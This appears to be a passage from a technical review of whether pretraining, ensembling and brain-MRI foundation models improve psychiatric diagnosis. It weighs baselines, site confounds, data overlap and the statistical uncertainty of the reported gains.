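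## What pretraining has gained in psychiatric diagnosis

One French research group has found that pretraining improves the diagnosis of some psychiatric disorders from brain scans but not others. Other groups have since pretrained models on 16 to 150 times as many scans. Their results on psychiatric diagnoses are less clear, partly because the test sets are small and the comparisons are sometimes unfair to simpler methods.

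### Pretraining on 10,000 healthy brains

Dufumier, Gori and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential of representation and transfer learning for anatomical neuroimaging*, compared deep networks with standard machine learning on schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism. The structural scans came from many sites, and each clinical dataset had at most about 1,000 people. Networks that started from random weights did about as well as the standard methods on all three diagnoses, and again on an external dataset. The networks and the linear models also relied on much the same brain regions. This suggests that the networks had not found complicated patterns that linear models miss.

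The team then pretrained networks on about 10,000 scans of healthy people, using a self-supervised task, a generative task (learning to produce realistic scans) or age prediction. Self-supervised pretraining combined with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, beat the standard methods by a wide margin on two of the three diagnoses. It did so on both internal and external test sets, so its advantage can't have come only from features specific to the hospitals in the training data.

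Unlike the standard methods, the winning method uses both pretraining and an ensemble, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining. Using an ensemble only for the deep networks is still reasonable. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so retraining it from different starting weights would produce the same model every time.

### Separating pretraining from ensembling

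Petiton and colleagues measured the two effects separately for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. All four had also worked on the 2024 study, so this is a closer look at the same method, not an independent replication. They pretrained a DenseNet121 on scans of healthy brains with the age-aware contrastive loss described in the previous section. For each disorder, they then trained 90 networks from those weights and 90 from random weights.

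The bipolar dataset had 832 people for training, 103 for validation and 131 for testing. The schizophrenia dataset was slightly larger, with 133 people in the test set. Both test sets included people from sites not in the training data. The table shows average AUCs.

| Networks averaged | Bipolar, random start | Bipolar, pretrained | Schizophrenia, random start | Schizophrenia, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
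| 1 | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.728 |
| 10 | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 0.739 |
| 40 | 0.751 | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.741 |

For bipolar disorder, pretraining raised the AUC of a single network by 0.035, and averaging ten networks trained from random starts raised it by 0.034. Doing both raised it by 0.059, nearly the sum of the two gains. A team without a pretrained network could therefore get about the same benefit by training ten ordinary ones and averaging them. For schizophrenia, averaging helped a little and pretraining made almost no difference.

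Ensembles help because averaging reduces the part of the networks' output that depends on their random starts. If that part has a variance of *v* and is independent across networks, averaging *T* networks reduces its variance to *v*/*T*, so ten networks remove 90% of the original variance and another 30 remove only a further 7.5%. This fits the table, where most of the improvement comes from the first ten networks. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the networks share, such as one caused by an unrepresentative group of training patients.

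Petiton and colleagues did not test a linear model, but in the same group's 2021 benchmark, one had an AUC of 0.78 for schizophrenia, higher than any schizophrenia figure above. The two studies tested different people, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are no reason to prefer the ensemble for schizophrenia.

It is unclear why pretraining helped with only one disorder. Petiton and colleagues cite the suggestion that schizophrenia is easier to detect because it changes the brain more. Networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that works (simplicity bias), so a network that has learned an obvious sign of schizophrenia may learn little else, whatever its starting weights. But schizophrenia was hardly easier to detect in these data. The random-start networks had AUCs of 0.725 for schizophrenia and 0.712 for bipolar disorder, and with ensembles the AUC was higher for bipolar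 disorder.

They also mention that schizophrenia makes the brain look older, which overlaps with what the network learned about age during pretraining. This overlap could make pretraining less useful for schizophrenia, rather than more useful as one might expect, if training on 933 people is enough for a network to learn the signs of ageing without pretraining. Testing this would require training on smaller groups of patients, where a pretrained network should have an advantage if the explanation is right.

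### Blending the weights of two networks

To find out how pretraining affects the result of training, Petiton and colleagues blended pairs of trained networks. If two networks have weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, a blend has the weights

*θ* = (1 − *λ*)*θ*₁ + *λθ*₂.

The blended network is the first network at *λ* = 0 and the second at *λ* = 1, and at *λ* = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. They measured the AUC at 30 values of *λ* without further training. If both networks lie in the same region of low loss, the blends should work about as well as the originals, but if the loss is higher somewhere between them, the AUC should drop.

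As described earlier, the AUC dropped between networks with random starts. For both disorders, it stayed high along an almost straight line between networks with the same pretrained start. The pretrained networks also stayed in the same region from their best pass through the data to the last of 200 passes, so the exact stopping point matters less.

A drop in AUC when two networks' weights are averaged does not prove that the networks rely on different features. One network's fifth filter may detect the same thing as another network's fortieth, and averaging position by position would then ruin both. Pretrained networks avoid this problem because their filters start in the same order. The published curves also show only a few selected pairs of networks.

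The experiment helps explain why pretrained networks give more consistent results. For schizophrenia, the standard deviation of the AUC across single networks was 0.017 with pretraining and 0.021 without. The experiment also fits the smaller benefit that pretrained networks get from ensembling (for bipolar disorder, 0.024 against 0.034 without pretraining), since averaging helps less when networks make the same mistakes. But staying in one region can't by itself explain the higher AUC for bipolar disorder, because the schizophrenia networks also stayed in one region and their AUC did not improve.

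### How uncertain the gain for bipolar disorder is

With ten networks, Petiton and colleagues report AUCs of 0.771 ± 0.007 for bipolar disorder with pretraining and 0.746 ± 0.010 without. They calculated the margins by drawing 100,000 random groups of ten from the 90 trained networks and measuring how much the AUC varied between groups. The difference is less certain than these margins make it look, because every group was tested on the same 131 people. The margins cover variation from random starts but not from the choice of people tested.

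A larger ensemble makes such a margin smaller without adding any information about patients. For schizophrenia with random starts, the margin fell from 0.021 for single networks to 0.004 for ensembles of 40. Ensembles of several thousand would bring it close to zero, even though the test set would still have only 133 people.

The standard error due to the choice of test people needs a different formula from the one for accuracy. A common approximation for an AUC of *A*, with *m* patients and *n* controls, is

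standard error² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*A*/(2 − *A*) − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²)] / (*mn*).

If about half of the 131 people were patients, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.042 for both ensembles. The 95% confidence interval is then plus or minus 0.08, so an AUC of 0.771 is compatible with a true value from about 0.69 to 0.85.

The difference between the ensembles is less uncertain than either AUC, because both ensembles labelled the same people. A test group with unusually obvious cases would raise both scores. If *r* is the correlation between the two sampling errors, the standard error of the difference is

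0.042 × √(2(1 − *r*)).

This is 0.027 if *r* is 0.8 and 0.019 if *r* is 0.9. The observed difference is 0.025, so its 95% range would include zero in both cases. The range would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.95. Two ensembles of the same network might be that strongly correlated, but the paper does not report the correlation. Petiton and colleagues could settle this without training new models by repeatedly resampling the test participants and recalculating the difference from the existing predictions.

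The external results from 2024 make it more likely that pretraining helps with some diagnoses. But both studies come from the same group, and no other group has yet shown the same gain on its own patients.

### A model pretrained on 164,707 scans

If 10,000 healthy scans help a little, a larger and more varied collection might help more. Researchers call a model pretrained on such a collection a foundation model. *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainFedFM, which learned to fill in hidden parts of 164,707 structural scans. Slightly over half of the scans came from UK Biobank, and the rest came from other healthy volunteers and from people with conditions such as dementia, Parkinson's disease, stroke and brain tumours.

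The pretraining was federated, which means that each site trains a copy of the network on its own scans and sends only the changed weights to a central server. The server combines the weights and sends the result back. Yu and colleagues simulated this with 42 sites and 150 rounds of training. Federated training could eventually let researchers use hospital scans that privacy rules prevent them from pooling.

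The evaluation of BrainFedFM covered 20 datasets, including one of patients with ADHD, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The task there was to identify which of the three disorders each patient had, which is closer to a psychiatrist's problem than separating patients from healthy volunteers. The model's balanced accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It correctly identified only 12.1% of patients in the diagnostic group where it performed worst.

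This dataset had 140 people, 28 of them in the test set, so the 95% margin is about plus or minus 19 percentage points and the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Three versions of the model, each tested on the same 11 patients, would score 12.1% if they gave four correct answers out of 33 between them. BrainFedFM led the runner-up by six points, or fewer than two patients.

It did much better on a larger Japanese dataset of 765 people, classifying them as having autism, depression, schizophrenia-spectrum disorder or no disorder. Its balanced accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. This is surprisingly high given how poorly models detect depression in larger samples. Differences between hospitals may have raised the score, because the researchers split the data by person and not by site. In another dataset from the same Japanese research programme, described earlier,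 all the autistic participants came from one site. Testing on hospitals left out of the training data would show how much of the accuracy remains.

On the ABIDE autism data, BrainFedFM had a balanced accuracy of 59.7% and an AUC of 0.645, compared with 53.2% and 0.564 for the same network trained from random weights. At face value, this gain from pretraining is larger than the one for bipolar disorder. But in the autism pipeline audit described earlier, a kernel machine reached a higher AUC (0.679) on functional connectivity from ABIDE, at sites that were not in its training data.

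### Whether the untrained network had a fair chance

The size of a gain from pretraining depends on how well researchers train the comparison network. Yu and colleagues used the same training settings for all their models, which may have favored the pretrained ones. A pretrained network needs only small adjustments, while a network with random weights has to learn everything from the new scans.

Some of their results suggest that the random-start network hardly learned at all. With half of the labelled data for dementia and for cannabis dependence, its balanced accuracy was exactly 50% in every fold, which is the score for giving everyone the same label. With three diagnoses, the same failure would give exactly 33.3%, so a baseline with that score in every fold would be weak evidence of what a network can achieve without pretraining.

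The training settings help explain this failure. On autism, dementia and cannabis dependence, the learning rate was 0.000001, and the training algorithm changes each weight by roughly that amount per step. The cannabis dataset had 54 people for training, and the network went through them ten times, which allows at most 540 steps. A weight could therefore move by about 0.0005, while random starting weights in a layer that receives 64 maps are typically around 0.03. Changes of less than 2% would leave random filters nearly random, though they may be enough to adjust filters that already work.

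Part of the 6.5-point gain probably comes from a poorly trained baseline, although many small changes can add up. The random-start network did score slightly above chance on autism, where training ran for 25 passes instead of ten. To measure the benefit of pretraining, researchers should use the validation set to choose the learning rate and length of training separately for each starting point.

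BrainFedFM also outperformed a model pretrained on the same scans with a simpler federated method, which had a balanced accuracy of 56.6% on autism. This comparison is fairer because both networks had pretrained weights. It supports the team's pretraining method but can't show how much pretraining itself contributes.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

For functional MRI, the obvious simple method is logistic regression on functional connectivity. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) compared it with several foundation models, including their own CortexMAE family. They had pretrained CortexMAE on 2,058 hours of scans from 980 young adults. The main version flattens the brain's surface into a two-dimensional map, so a scan becomes a kind of video. During pretraining, the researchers hid 90% of this video and the model filled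 it in.

Lane and colleagues' comparison included six foundation models from other teams, and the diagnostic tasks included autism (826 people) and ADHD (430 people). For every model, they kept the pretrained weights fixed, trained a logistic regression on its outputs, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. No model was clearly the best at predicting diagnoses, age or sex, and all struggled to beat plain functional connectivity.

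The models had still learned something about brain activity. CortexMAE was much better than the earlier models at recognising what a person was doing during a 16-second clip, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger. Such activities change the signal strongly within seconds. A model has to infer a psychiatric diagnosis from weak differences between people, and functional connectivity already condenses several minutes of data into a form that suits this purpose. CortexMAE may be at a disadvantage because it processes only 16 seconds at a time, but several of the other models process the whole series and did not reliably do better.

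The null result has limits. Fine-tuning all the weights might have improved the foundation models. CortexMAE was also pretrained on data from adults aged 22 to 35, while many participants in the autism and ADHD collections are children or teenagers. And the datasets are too small to detect a slight gain. Even if the 826 people in the autism data are treated as independent tests, the margin of error for an accuracy of 65% is about plus or minus three percentage points. Still, Lane and colleagues had every reason to hope their own model would win, which makes their negative finding more convincing than another narrow win would be.

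Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for structural scans in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, against a convolutional network trained from scratch. They pretrained their foundation model, Neuro-JEPA, on 1.55 million hospital scans of 282,693 patients. It learned to predict a condensed description of the hidden parts of a scan instead of the brightness of each voxel. On public datasets, Neuro-JEPA was the only one of four foundation models that beat the convolutional network on average. The other three were sometimes better and sometimes worse.

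This is encouraging for large-scale pretraining, but the average is weak evidence about psychiatry. The 12 public datasets include one on ADHD, one on autism and one with several psychiatric disorders, while most of the others concern dementia, Parkinson's disease, stroke or tumours. A model could outperform others on average because of its results on those neurological conditions, without any improvement on ADHD.

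Huang and colleagues also argue that the pretraining method matters more than the number of scans, because Neuro-JEPA beat NeuroVFM, a model pretrained on about five million scans. However, they fine-tuned all the weights of every model except NeuroVFM, which may explain some of the difference. BrainFedFM and Neuro-JEPA each came first in their own developers' tests, and neither set of tests included the other model.

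A small ADHD study shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Kao and colleagues, whose low-rank updates to a network pretrained on CT images appeared in the previous section, report 71.9% accuracy. They used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water and so gives information about the brain's wiring. They also trained two networks both with and without pretraining on medical images.

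| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D U-Net | None | 57.4% | 0.673 |
| 3D U-Net | CT | 60.0% | 0.557 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | None | 59.3% | 0.710 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | CT and MRI (MedicalNet) | 60.0% | 0.579 |
| Low-rank updates, version chosen for accuracy | CT | 71.9% | 0.630 |
| Low-rank updates, version chosen for AUC | CT | 63.0% | 0.716 |

Of the 129 participants, 76 had ADHD, so labelling everyone as having ADHD would give an accuracy of 58.9%. The version with 71.9% accuracy had a lower AUC than the ResNet trained from scratch. The version with the highest AUC, 0.716, beat that ResNet by only 0.006. No version did well on both measures. The 71.9% is probably also too high, because there was no separate test set.

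Kao and colleagues trained two networks both with and without pretraining, and pretraining lowered the AUC of each by more than 0.1. This could partly be chance, since the study had only 129 people. They suggest that a network can't transfer much between types of image without a suitable method of adaptation. Diffusion maps look very different from CT images and ordinary structural scans, so the pretrained filters may have been a worse starting point than random ones. This would also explain why pretraining worked better for bipolar disorder, where it used scans of healthy brains prepared in the same way as the patients' scans.

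### Strokes, tumours and age

Pretraining has worked better on the tasks in the FOMO25 challenge, which Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*. Teams pretrained their own models, then adapted them to recognise infarcts (tissue that has died from lack of blood), outline meningiomas (a type of tumour) and predict age. In one track, all teams pretrained on the same 60,529 scans.

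The organisers deliberately provided few labelled cases. Those for infarcts and tumours came from hospitals in India, and those for age came from Boston. The hidden test scans all came from Denmark. The table shows the best result on each task in the track with shared pretraining data.

| Task | Labelled cases for adaptation | Test cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct or no infarct | 21 | 320 | AUC 0.789 |
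| Outlining a meningioma | 23 | 107 | Overlap with expert outline 0.26 out of 1 |
| Predicting age | 200 | 800 | Average error 11.0 years |

On all three tasks, the best pretrained model beat a model trained from scratch on the same labelled cases. It also beat specialist models trained from scratch on data from the same setting as the test scans. An AUC of 0.789 with only 21 labelled cases, at hospitals in another country, is much stronger evidence of transfer than any of the psychiatric results.

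The organisers compared the baselines with the best of ten entries, which somewhat favours pretraining. For infarcts, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.025, so the best of ten equally good entries would still have scored about 0.04 above their true level. The actual AUCs varied far more than that, from 0.440 to 0.789, so pretraining alone did not guarantee a useful model. The results, especially the tumour outlines, were far from good enough for clinical use.

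Small models did about as well as large ones, and longer pretraining brought no reliable benefit. More data helped with only some tasks. One team entered both the shared-data track and a track that allowed any pretraining data. With unrestricted data, its error in predicting age fell from 11.0 to 6.8 years, but its AUC for infarcts also fell, from 0.782 to 0.625. Pretraining a model to fill in hidden regions tended to suit outlining tumours, while combining this with contrastive learning tended to suit recognising infarcts. The entry with the best AUC for infarcts did very badly on the other two tasks.

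Transfer learning can be expected to work better for infarcts and tumours than for psychiatric diagnoses for several reasons, the most basic being that infarcts and tumours are visible. Medically trained members of the organising team labelled the infarcts and outlined the tumours by looking at the scans, so the images contained the information needed for the right answer. A psychiatrist bases a diagnosis on an interview, and the scan may not contain enough information to reproduce it. Pretraining can make a sign in a scan easier to find, but it can't supply information that the scan lacks.

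Visible damage also has a large effect on the error in the usual pretraining tasks. Suppose an infarct covers 10,000 voxels, each three units brighter than healthy tissue. A network that fills in healthy tissue there makes a total squared error of 10,000 × 3² = 90,000. Now suppose a psychiatric disorder shrinks a hippocampus of 3,500 voxels by 2%, which changes 70 voxels at its edge by one unit each. Missing that change adds an error of 70. Pretraining therefore pushes a network much harder to represent infarcts, provided that the scans include some, as hospital archives do.

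Another difference is that infarcts look much alike in the types of scan doctors use to find them, so a few labelled examples can be enough. People with the same psychiatric diagnosis may differ from controls in different ways, and 21 patients could not represent all of those differences. Similarly, BrainFedFM's balanced accuracy was 84.0% for multiple sclerosis, which leaves visible damage in the brain, but 59.7% for autism.

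Pretraining also helped with predicting age, even though ageing leaves no lesion. Ageing does change many parts of the brain at once, and a person's recorded age is almost never wrong. A strong signal and reliable labels may therefore matter more than an abnormality that a radiologist could point to.

The number of labelled cases could also partly explain the contrast with psychiatry. The FOMO25 teams had 21 cases for infarcts, while Petiton and colleagues had more than 800 people for each disorder. Pretraining has much more room to improve on a network trained from scratch when there are only 21 cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers could adapt the same pretrained model to infarcts and to schizophrenia, using 20, 100 and 500 labelled cases of each, and compare it at each size with a carefully trained network that started from random weights.

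## Which causes of fragility pretraining leaves in place

Transfer learning solves the small-data problem in psychiatric diagnosis only if four things are true:

1. Most of the error comes from having to learn features on few patients.
2. Features learned from other people's brains contain signs of the illness.
3. Those features don't offer the model shortcuts, such as the identity of the scanner.
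4. Researchers measure the gain on people whom the network has not seen in either stage of training.

The evidence supports the first of these best, and even there only in part.

### How much error comes from too few patients

If learning features is the main difficulty, pretraining should help most when there are the fewest patients. *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics* found this pattern with functional MRI. Pretraining improved the classification of autism with 15 people per class, but the advantage nearly disappeared as more labelled participants were added. For schizophrenia, pretraining helped at almost every sample size, and most at the smallest ones.

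The autism result also shows the limit of pretraining's benefit. Once the two networks perform equally well, the error they share must have another source or need far more patients to fix. The depression results suggest the same, since the models that Winter and colleagues tested had no filters to learn and still reached at most 62% accuracy.

Pretraining also does not make the test set larger. In their bipolar study, Petiton and colleagues tested on 131 people, so the results have the same wide margin of error whatever weights the model starts from.

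### Signs of illness in features from healthy brains

Leonardsen, Peng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep neural networks learn general and clinically relevant representations* that networks trained on brain age learn clinically relevant features. Barbano and colleagues later found some support for this when they froze several pretrained encoders and trained linear classifiers on the outputs. For broadly defined schizophrenia, balanced accuracy was 59% with an encoder trained without ages and 66% to 70% with three encoders trained with ages. For autism, the figures were 54% without ages and 55% to 59% with them. These results fit the brain-age gap, which is clear in schizophrenia and almost absent in autism.

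Training on age may discard information about cortical folding, which begins in the last trimester of pregnancy and remains fairly stable after birth. CEA's *AI to Reveal the Neurodevelopmental Component of Psychiatric Disorders* (2026) describes work on this folding as a marker of early brain development, when schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism may partly originate.

Pretraining a network to reconstruct hidden parts of a scan should help it retain more information about the anatomy, apart from very small changes. But it also rewards the network for recognising the scanner, because the network has to reproduce contrast and noise, which differ between machines.

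Petiton and colleagues mention that schizophrenia overlaps with brain ageing, which could explain why pretraining brought no gain for schizophrenia if the encoder does not separate the effects of illness from those of age. Suppose patients' brains look three years older than they are on average, and the brain-age gap has a standard deviation of six years within each group. A model given everyone's real age can use the gap, which has an effect size of 3/6 = 0.5 and gives an AUC of 0.64. A model given only how old each brain looks cannot tell a 30-year-old patient from a healthy 33-year-old. If real ages have a standard deviation of ten years, the effect size falls to 3/√(6² + 10²) = 0.26 and the AUC to 0.57.

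This applies most directly to a frozen encoder. Petiton and colleagues kept training the network after pretraining, so it could have learned to separate the two. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the classifier each person's age as an extra input. If it is right, the extra input should help the pretrained network more than one trained from scratch.

A simpler check compares a pretrained network with an untrained copy. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) compared three versions of one network design: one pretrained on about 41,000 UK Biobank scans, one pretrained on CT scans, and one left at its random starting weights. Rahbar froze all three and used their outputs at five depths to predict sex, age and autism in ABIDE. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the pretrained version led by at least 0.05 in one of 30 comparisons, and the untrained version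 did so in nine.

All three versions predicted these characteristics weakly, so the comparison could have missed a small gain. Rahbar also did very little preprocessing and left the skull in the scans. Still, if a frozen pretrained network does no better than random filters, there is no evidence that it learned signs of autism during pretraining.

### Site information in pretrained features

A classifier can still use the scanner as a shortcut to the diagnosis when its encoder was pretrained on healthy people. Pretraining without diagnoses can't teach the encoder that a particular scanner goes with an illness, but the encoder can preserve traces of the scanner. The classifier can then learn the link between scanner and diagnosis when it is trained on labeled scans.

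Researchers built a public test of this around OpenBHB (Open Big Healthy Brains), a common source of pretraining data. According to IEEE DataPort, it combines more than 5,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 88 from ten public datasets. The accompanying paper, *OpenBHB* (2022), warns that large collections are often biased by the centre that made the images.

Baobab Lab's *Age prediction with site-effect removal* describes the resulting challenge. Teams submit an encoder, and the organisers train simple linear models on its output to predict each person's age and site. A good encoder predicts age accurately, including at new sites, while revealing little about the site. The score, which should be low, is

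(balanced accuracy for site)^0.3 × (average error in age at new sites).

The table shows results on grey-matter maps for two networks, each trained in three ways. The contrastive loss, from *Contrastive learning for regression in multi-site brain age prediction* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022), pushes two people's features apart more strongly the more their ages differ.

| Network | Method | Age error, known sites | Age error, new sites | Accuracy in identifying the site |
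|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Ordinary training | 2.55 years | 7.13 years | 8.0% |
| DenseNet121 | ComBat | 5.92 years | 10.48 years | 2.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Contrastive loss | 2.85 years | 4.43 years | 5.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 2.67 years | 4.18 years | 6.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ComBat | 4.15 years | 4.76 years | 4.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Contrastive loss | 2.55 years | 3.76 years | 5.1% |

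With so many sites, guessing would identify the right one less than 2% of the time. All the ordinary networks did better than that, and DenseNet121's accuracy reached 15.2% on quasi-raw scans. DenseNet121's error was also almost three times as large at new sites as at known ones, although its error at known sites was tied for the lowest in the table.

A scan's site is much easier to recognise when there are fewer candidate sites and the scans have had less preparation. In Rahbar's study, the deepest layer of the brain-pretrained network identified which of six ABIDE sites a scan came from with a score of 0.95, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the untrained copy scored 0.96. The score was still 0.95 when Rahbar shrank each scan to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid and used no network at all. Correcting for age, sex and diagnosis made little difference. Pretraining therefore did not create the site information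 or remove it.

*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in two foundation models for functional MRI, BrainLM and SwiFT. On the ADHD-200 data, the models' frozen features identified which of nine groups of scans a person belonged to with 85% to 94% accuracy, depending on the classifier. Accuracy for diagnosing ADHD was 65% to 71%.

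Even those diagnostic figures may reflect little about the brain. Of the 760 participants, 64% were controls, and two sites had no patients. Based on the published counts, a model that used only the site and predicted the more common label there would be right 67% of the time.

Tao and colleagues also created an extreme confound by taking all the controls from one site and all the patients from another. Accuracy with SwiFT's features was 100%, whichever site supplied the patients. When they used everyone from both sites, accuracy was 61%.

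Site information does less harm if every site has a similar share of patients, as in the ABIDE data that Tao and colleagues used, because it then acts mainly as noise. An encoder that reveals the site is therefore a reason to check whether a diagnostic model used that information, not proof that it did.

### The cost of removing site information

In the OpenBHB challenge, ComBat removed most of the site information from DenseNet121 but more than doubled the age error at known sites, possibly in part because sites recruited people of different ages. The contrastive loss removed less site information than ComBat, but it also lowered the age error at new sites, so reducing site information doesn't always make age predictions less accurate.

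Correcting the features after pretraining takes less computation but can leave site information that a linear classifier misses. After Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to BrainLM's features, a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying the site fell from 94% to 29%, about the same as always guessing the largest site. A nonlinear classifier still reached 64%. Accuracy in classifying ADHD hardly changed after the correction.

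Rahbar removed site information by repeatedly training a linear site classifier and deleting the combinations of features it relied on. When the task was to predict one label per person, this did little harm but did not significantly improve performance at new sites. When the task was to outline brain structures, applying the procedure at all five depths of the network reduced overlap with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Deleting an equal number of random combinations left overlap at 0.83, so the features that identified the site evidently also described the anatomy.

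### People and sites that appear in both stages

A test of transfer learning can be unfair even without ordinary leakage in the second stage, because the pretraining data may contain the same scan as the test set, a different scan of the same person, or scans of other people from the same site.

Identical scans are the easiest to find, if both collections are public and nobody has altered the files. Finding the same person is harder, because a volunteer can take part in several studies and receive a new identifier in each. Even within one collection, identifiers can be unreliable. *Robust Brain Age Estimation via Regression Models and MRI-derived Features* (2023) excluded 18 OpenBHB records because they had duplicate identifiers with conflicting ages.

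An encoder may have been pretrained on scans from a hospital that is new to the classifier. Many researchers would not call this leakage if the scans are of different people, but it does change what the test result means. *Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia* shows how much the unsupervised first stage can matter. A model trained at one site had an accuracy of 55% at another, not significantly better than chance. After the researchers updated its unsupervised stage with additional unlabelled scans, accuracy was 70%. As with site correction, this helps only a hospital that can supply scans in advance.

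The clearest cases of overlap between pretraining and test data come from other kinds of data. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) compared the pretraining data of several EEG models with the datasets used to test them. The public BIOT checkpoint had been trained on 88.6% of the test examples in one dataset, including their labels. LaBraM had been pretrained on an entire test collection, and no version trained without it exists. The paper marked both results in its tables but kept them because other teams use these models for comparison.

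*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) estimates how much overlap between pretraining and test data can help in forecasting. In one benchmark, three test datasets had been part of some models' pretraining. On those datasets, those models had an advantage in squared error of 47% to 184% over the best models not pretrained on them. (The larger figure presumably means that the other models' error was 184% higher.) On the remaining datasets, the best foundation model's advantage was 0.3% to 14%. The datasets differed in other ways too, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

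Overlap does not always matter this much, since a network may see a scan without memorising it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) separates exposure from memorisation by planting rainfall records in a training set between 1 and 32 times each, then checking whether the model predicted them unusually well. A similar experiment with brain scans would be useful.

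Recent work on brain models mostly guards against using the same people for pretraining and testing. Yu and colleagues state that BrainFedFM's pretraining and test data share no participants, but they give no such rule for sites. Petiton and colleagues used differently named collections for pretraining and diagnosis, and their test sets included sites absent from the second stage of training. Overlap is also unlikely to be a problem for Rahbar's UK Biobank network, because ABIDE has different participants and scanners.

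### When pretraining included only the controls

OpenBHB includes healthy controls from ABIDE but none of the autistic participants. A team that pretrains on OpenBHB and then tests on ABIDE may therefore have an encoder that was trained on many of the test controls but none of the test patients.

Pretraining on scans from only the control group is more dangerous than pretraining on scans from both groups. Suppose that including a scan in pretraining shifts one of the encoder's features by half a standard deviation, and that autism has no effect on the scan. If pretraining included everyone's scans, the shift is the same in both groups and the AUC is 0.5. If it included only the controls' scans, the classifier can use the shift to distinguish controls from autistic people, and the AUC is Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64, even though the encoder was pretrained without diagnoses.

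Splitting the ABIDE participants by person would not reveal the problem, because the encoder was pretrained on the controls in both the training and test groups. Holding out a whole site would not reveal it either if the pretraining data included that site's controls.

Barbano and colleagues pretrained their anatomy-based model on OpenBHB, including the ABIDE controls, and then tested it on ABIDE. In describing their data and experiments, they don't mention removing the shared controls. The effect of this overlap was probably small, since balanced accuracy for autism was only 53% to 57% across the main versions of the model. It might be larger for a network that memorises more, or when a team fine-tunes every weight.

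One way to measure the effect of including ABIDE in pretraining is to pretrain the encoder again without it. Another way, which takes less computation, is to compare the autism scores of controls whose scans were used in pretraining with those of controls from the same sites whose scans were not. If the first group has lower scores, the test result is too high.

### Choosing among checkpoints and adaptation methods

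A researcher with 100 patients can now download several pretrained networks, take features from any of their layers, and freeze or fine-tune each network. Eight networks and five layers give 40 combinations, before any choice about fine-tuning.

Suppose all 40 combinations have a true AUC of 0.70 and the test set has 65 patients and 65 controls. The standard error of each AUC is about 0.046. The errors are correlated because every combination is tested on the same people. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.8, the part of the error that differs between combinations has a standard deviation of 0.046 × √0.2 = 0.021. The best of 40 independent draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured AUC would be about 0.74. This gain of 0.04, due entirely to selection, is slightly larger than the gain from pretraining for bipolar disorder.

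Barbano and colleagues' results show how unstable such comparisons can be. Their schizophrenia dataset included nine people with bipolar disorder, so classifying one more of them correctly or incorrectly changes balanced accuracy by more than five percentage points. Four versions of their model had balanced accuracies of 56%, 63%, 72% and 84% for that diagnosis. When they used seven types of anatomical measurement in pretraining instead of three, the best version's accuracy fell to 67%.

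Splitting the data only once can have a similar effect. In one random split of ABIDE, Rahbar found that the pretrained networks outperformed the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. The largest gap was for autism, where balanced accuracy was about 62% with pretraining and 54% without. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank to roughly one percentage point.

A private test set only partly protects against biased results if teams can use it repeatedly. Baobab Lab's ranking for the OpenBHB challenge lists 92 entries, 91 of them from one account. Many were variants in a systematic comparison, and the published version ranked fourth, so the team did not simply report its best score. But the team's paper compares settings by their results on the test data, and doing the same with a small psychiatric test set would produce a much larger bias.

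Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint, layer and adaptation method on validation data, inside each fold of a nested cross-validation. Rahbar also recommends reporting results for an untrained copy of the network and for the raw input. These comparisons take little computing time and show whether the pretrained weights contributed anything.

### Causes and remedies

The table sets out the effect of pretraining on each cause of fragility, along with more direct remedies.

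| Cause | Effect of pretraining | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to few training patients | Reduces it, mostly when patients are very scarce | More patients, simpler models, averaging several networks |
| Chance in a small test set | Leaves it | More test patients |
| Reporting the best of many results | Can worsen it by adding checkpoints, layers and adaptation methods | Choosing on validation data, then testing once |
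| Leakage within the clinical data | Leaves it | Splitting by person before any selection or fitting |
| Overlap between pretraining and test data | Introduces it | Checking identities across collections, or pretraining again without the test collection |
| Differences between sites and scanners | Usually leaves them, though some training methods reduce them | Recruiting patients and controls at every site, and testing at new sites |
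| Head motion and medication | Leaves them | Recording them, matching on them where possible, and testing for their influence |
| Different kinds of patients at new hospitals | May help if the pretraining data are varied, but can't replace missing kinds of patients | Training on patients like those the clinic sees |
| Weak signs of illness in the scan | Can make existing signs easier to find, or discard them | Longer scans or more informative measurements |
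| Unreliable diagnoses | Leaves them | Structured interviews and repeated assessments |

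## What a diagnostic claim needs before it can guide care

Suppose a model separates patients from healthy volunteers with 75% accuracy, even at hospitals that weren't involved in developing it. Few psychiatric models have done this, but a doctor still couldn't rely on the model. The people who come to a clinic differ from research volunteers, and the doctor already knows a good deal about them.

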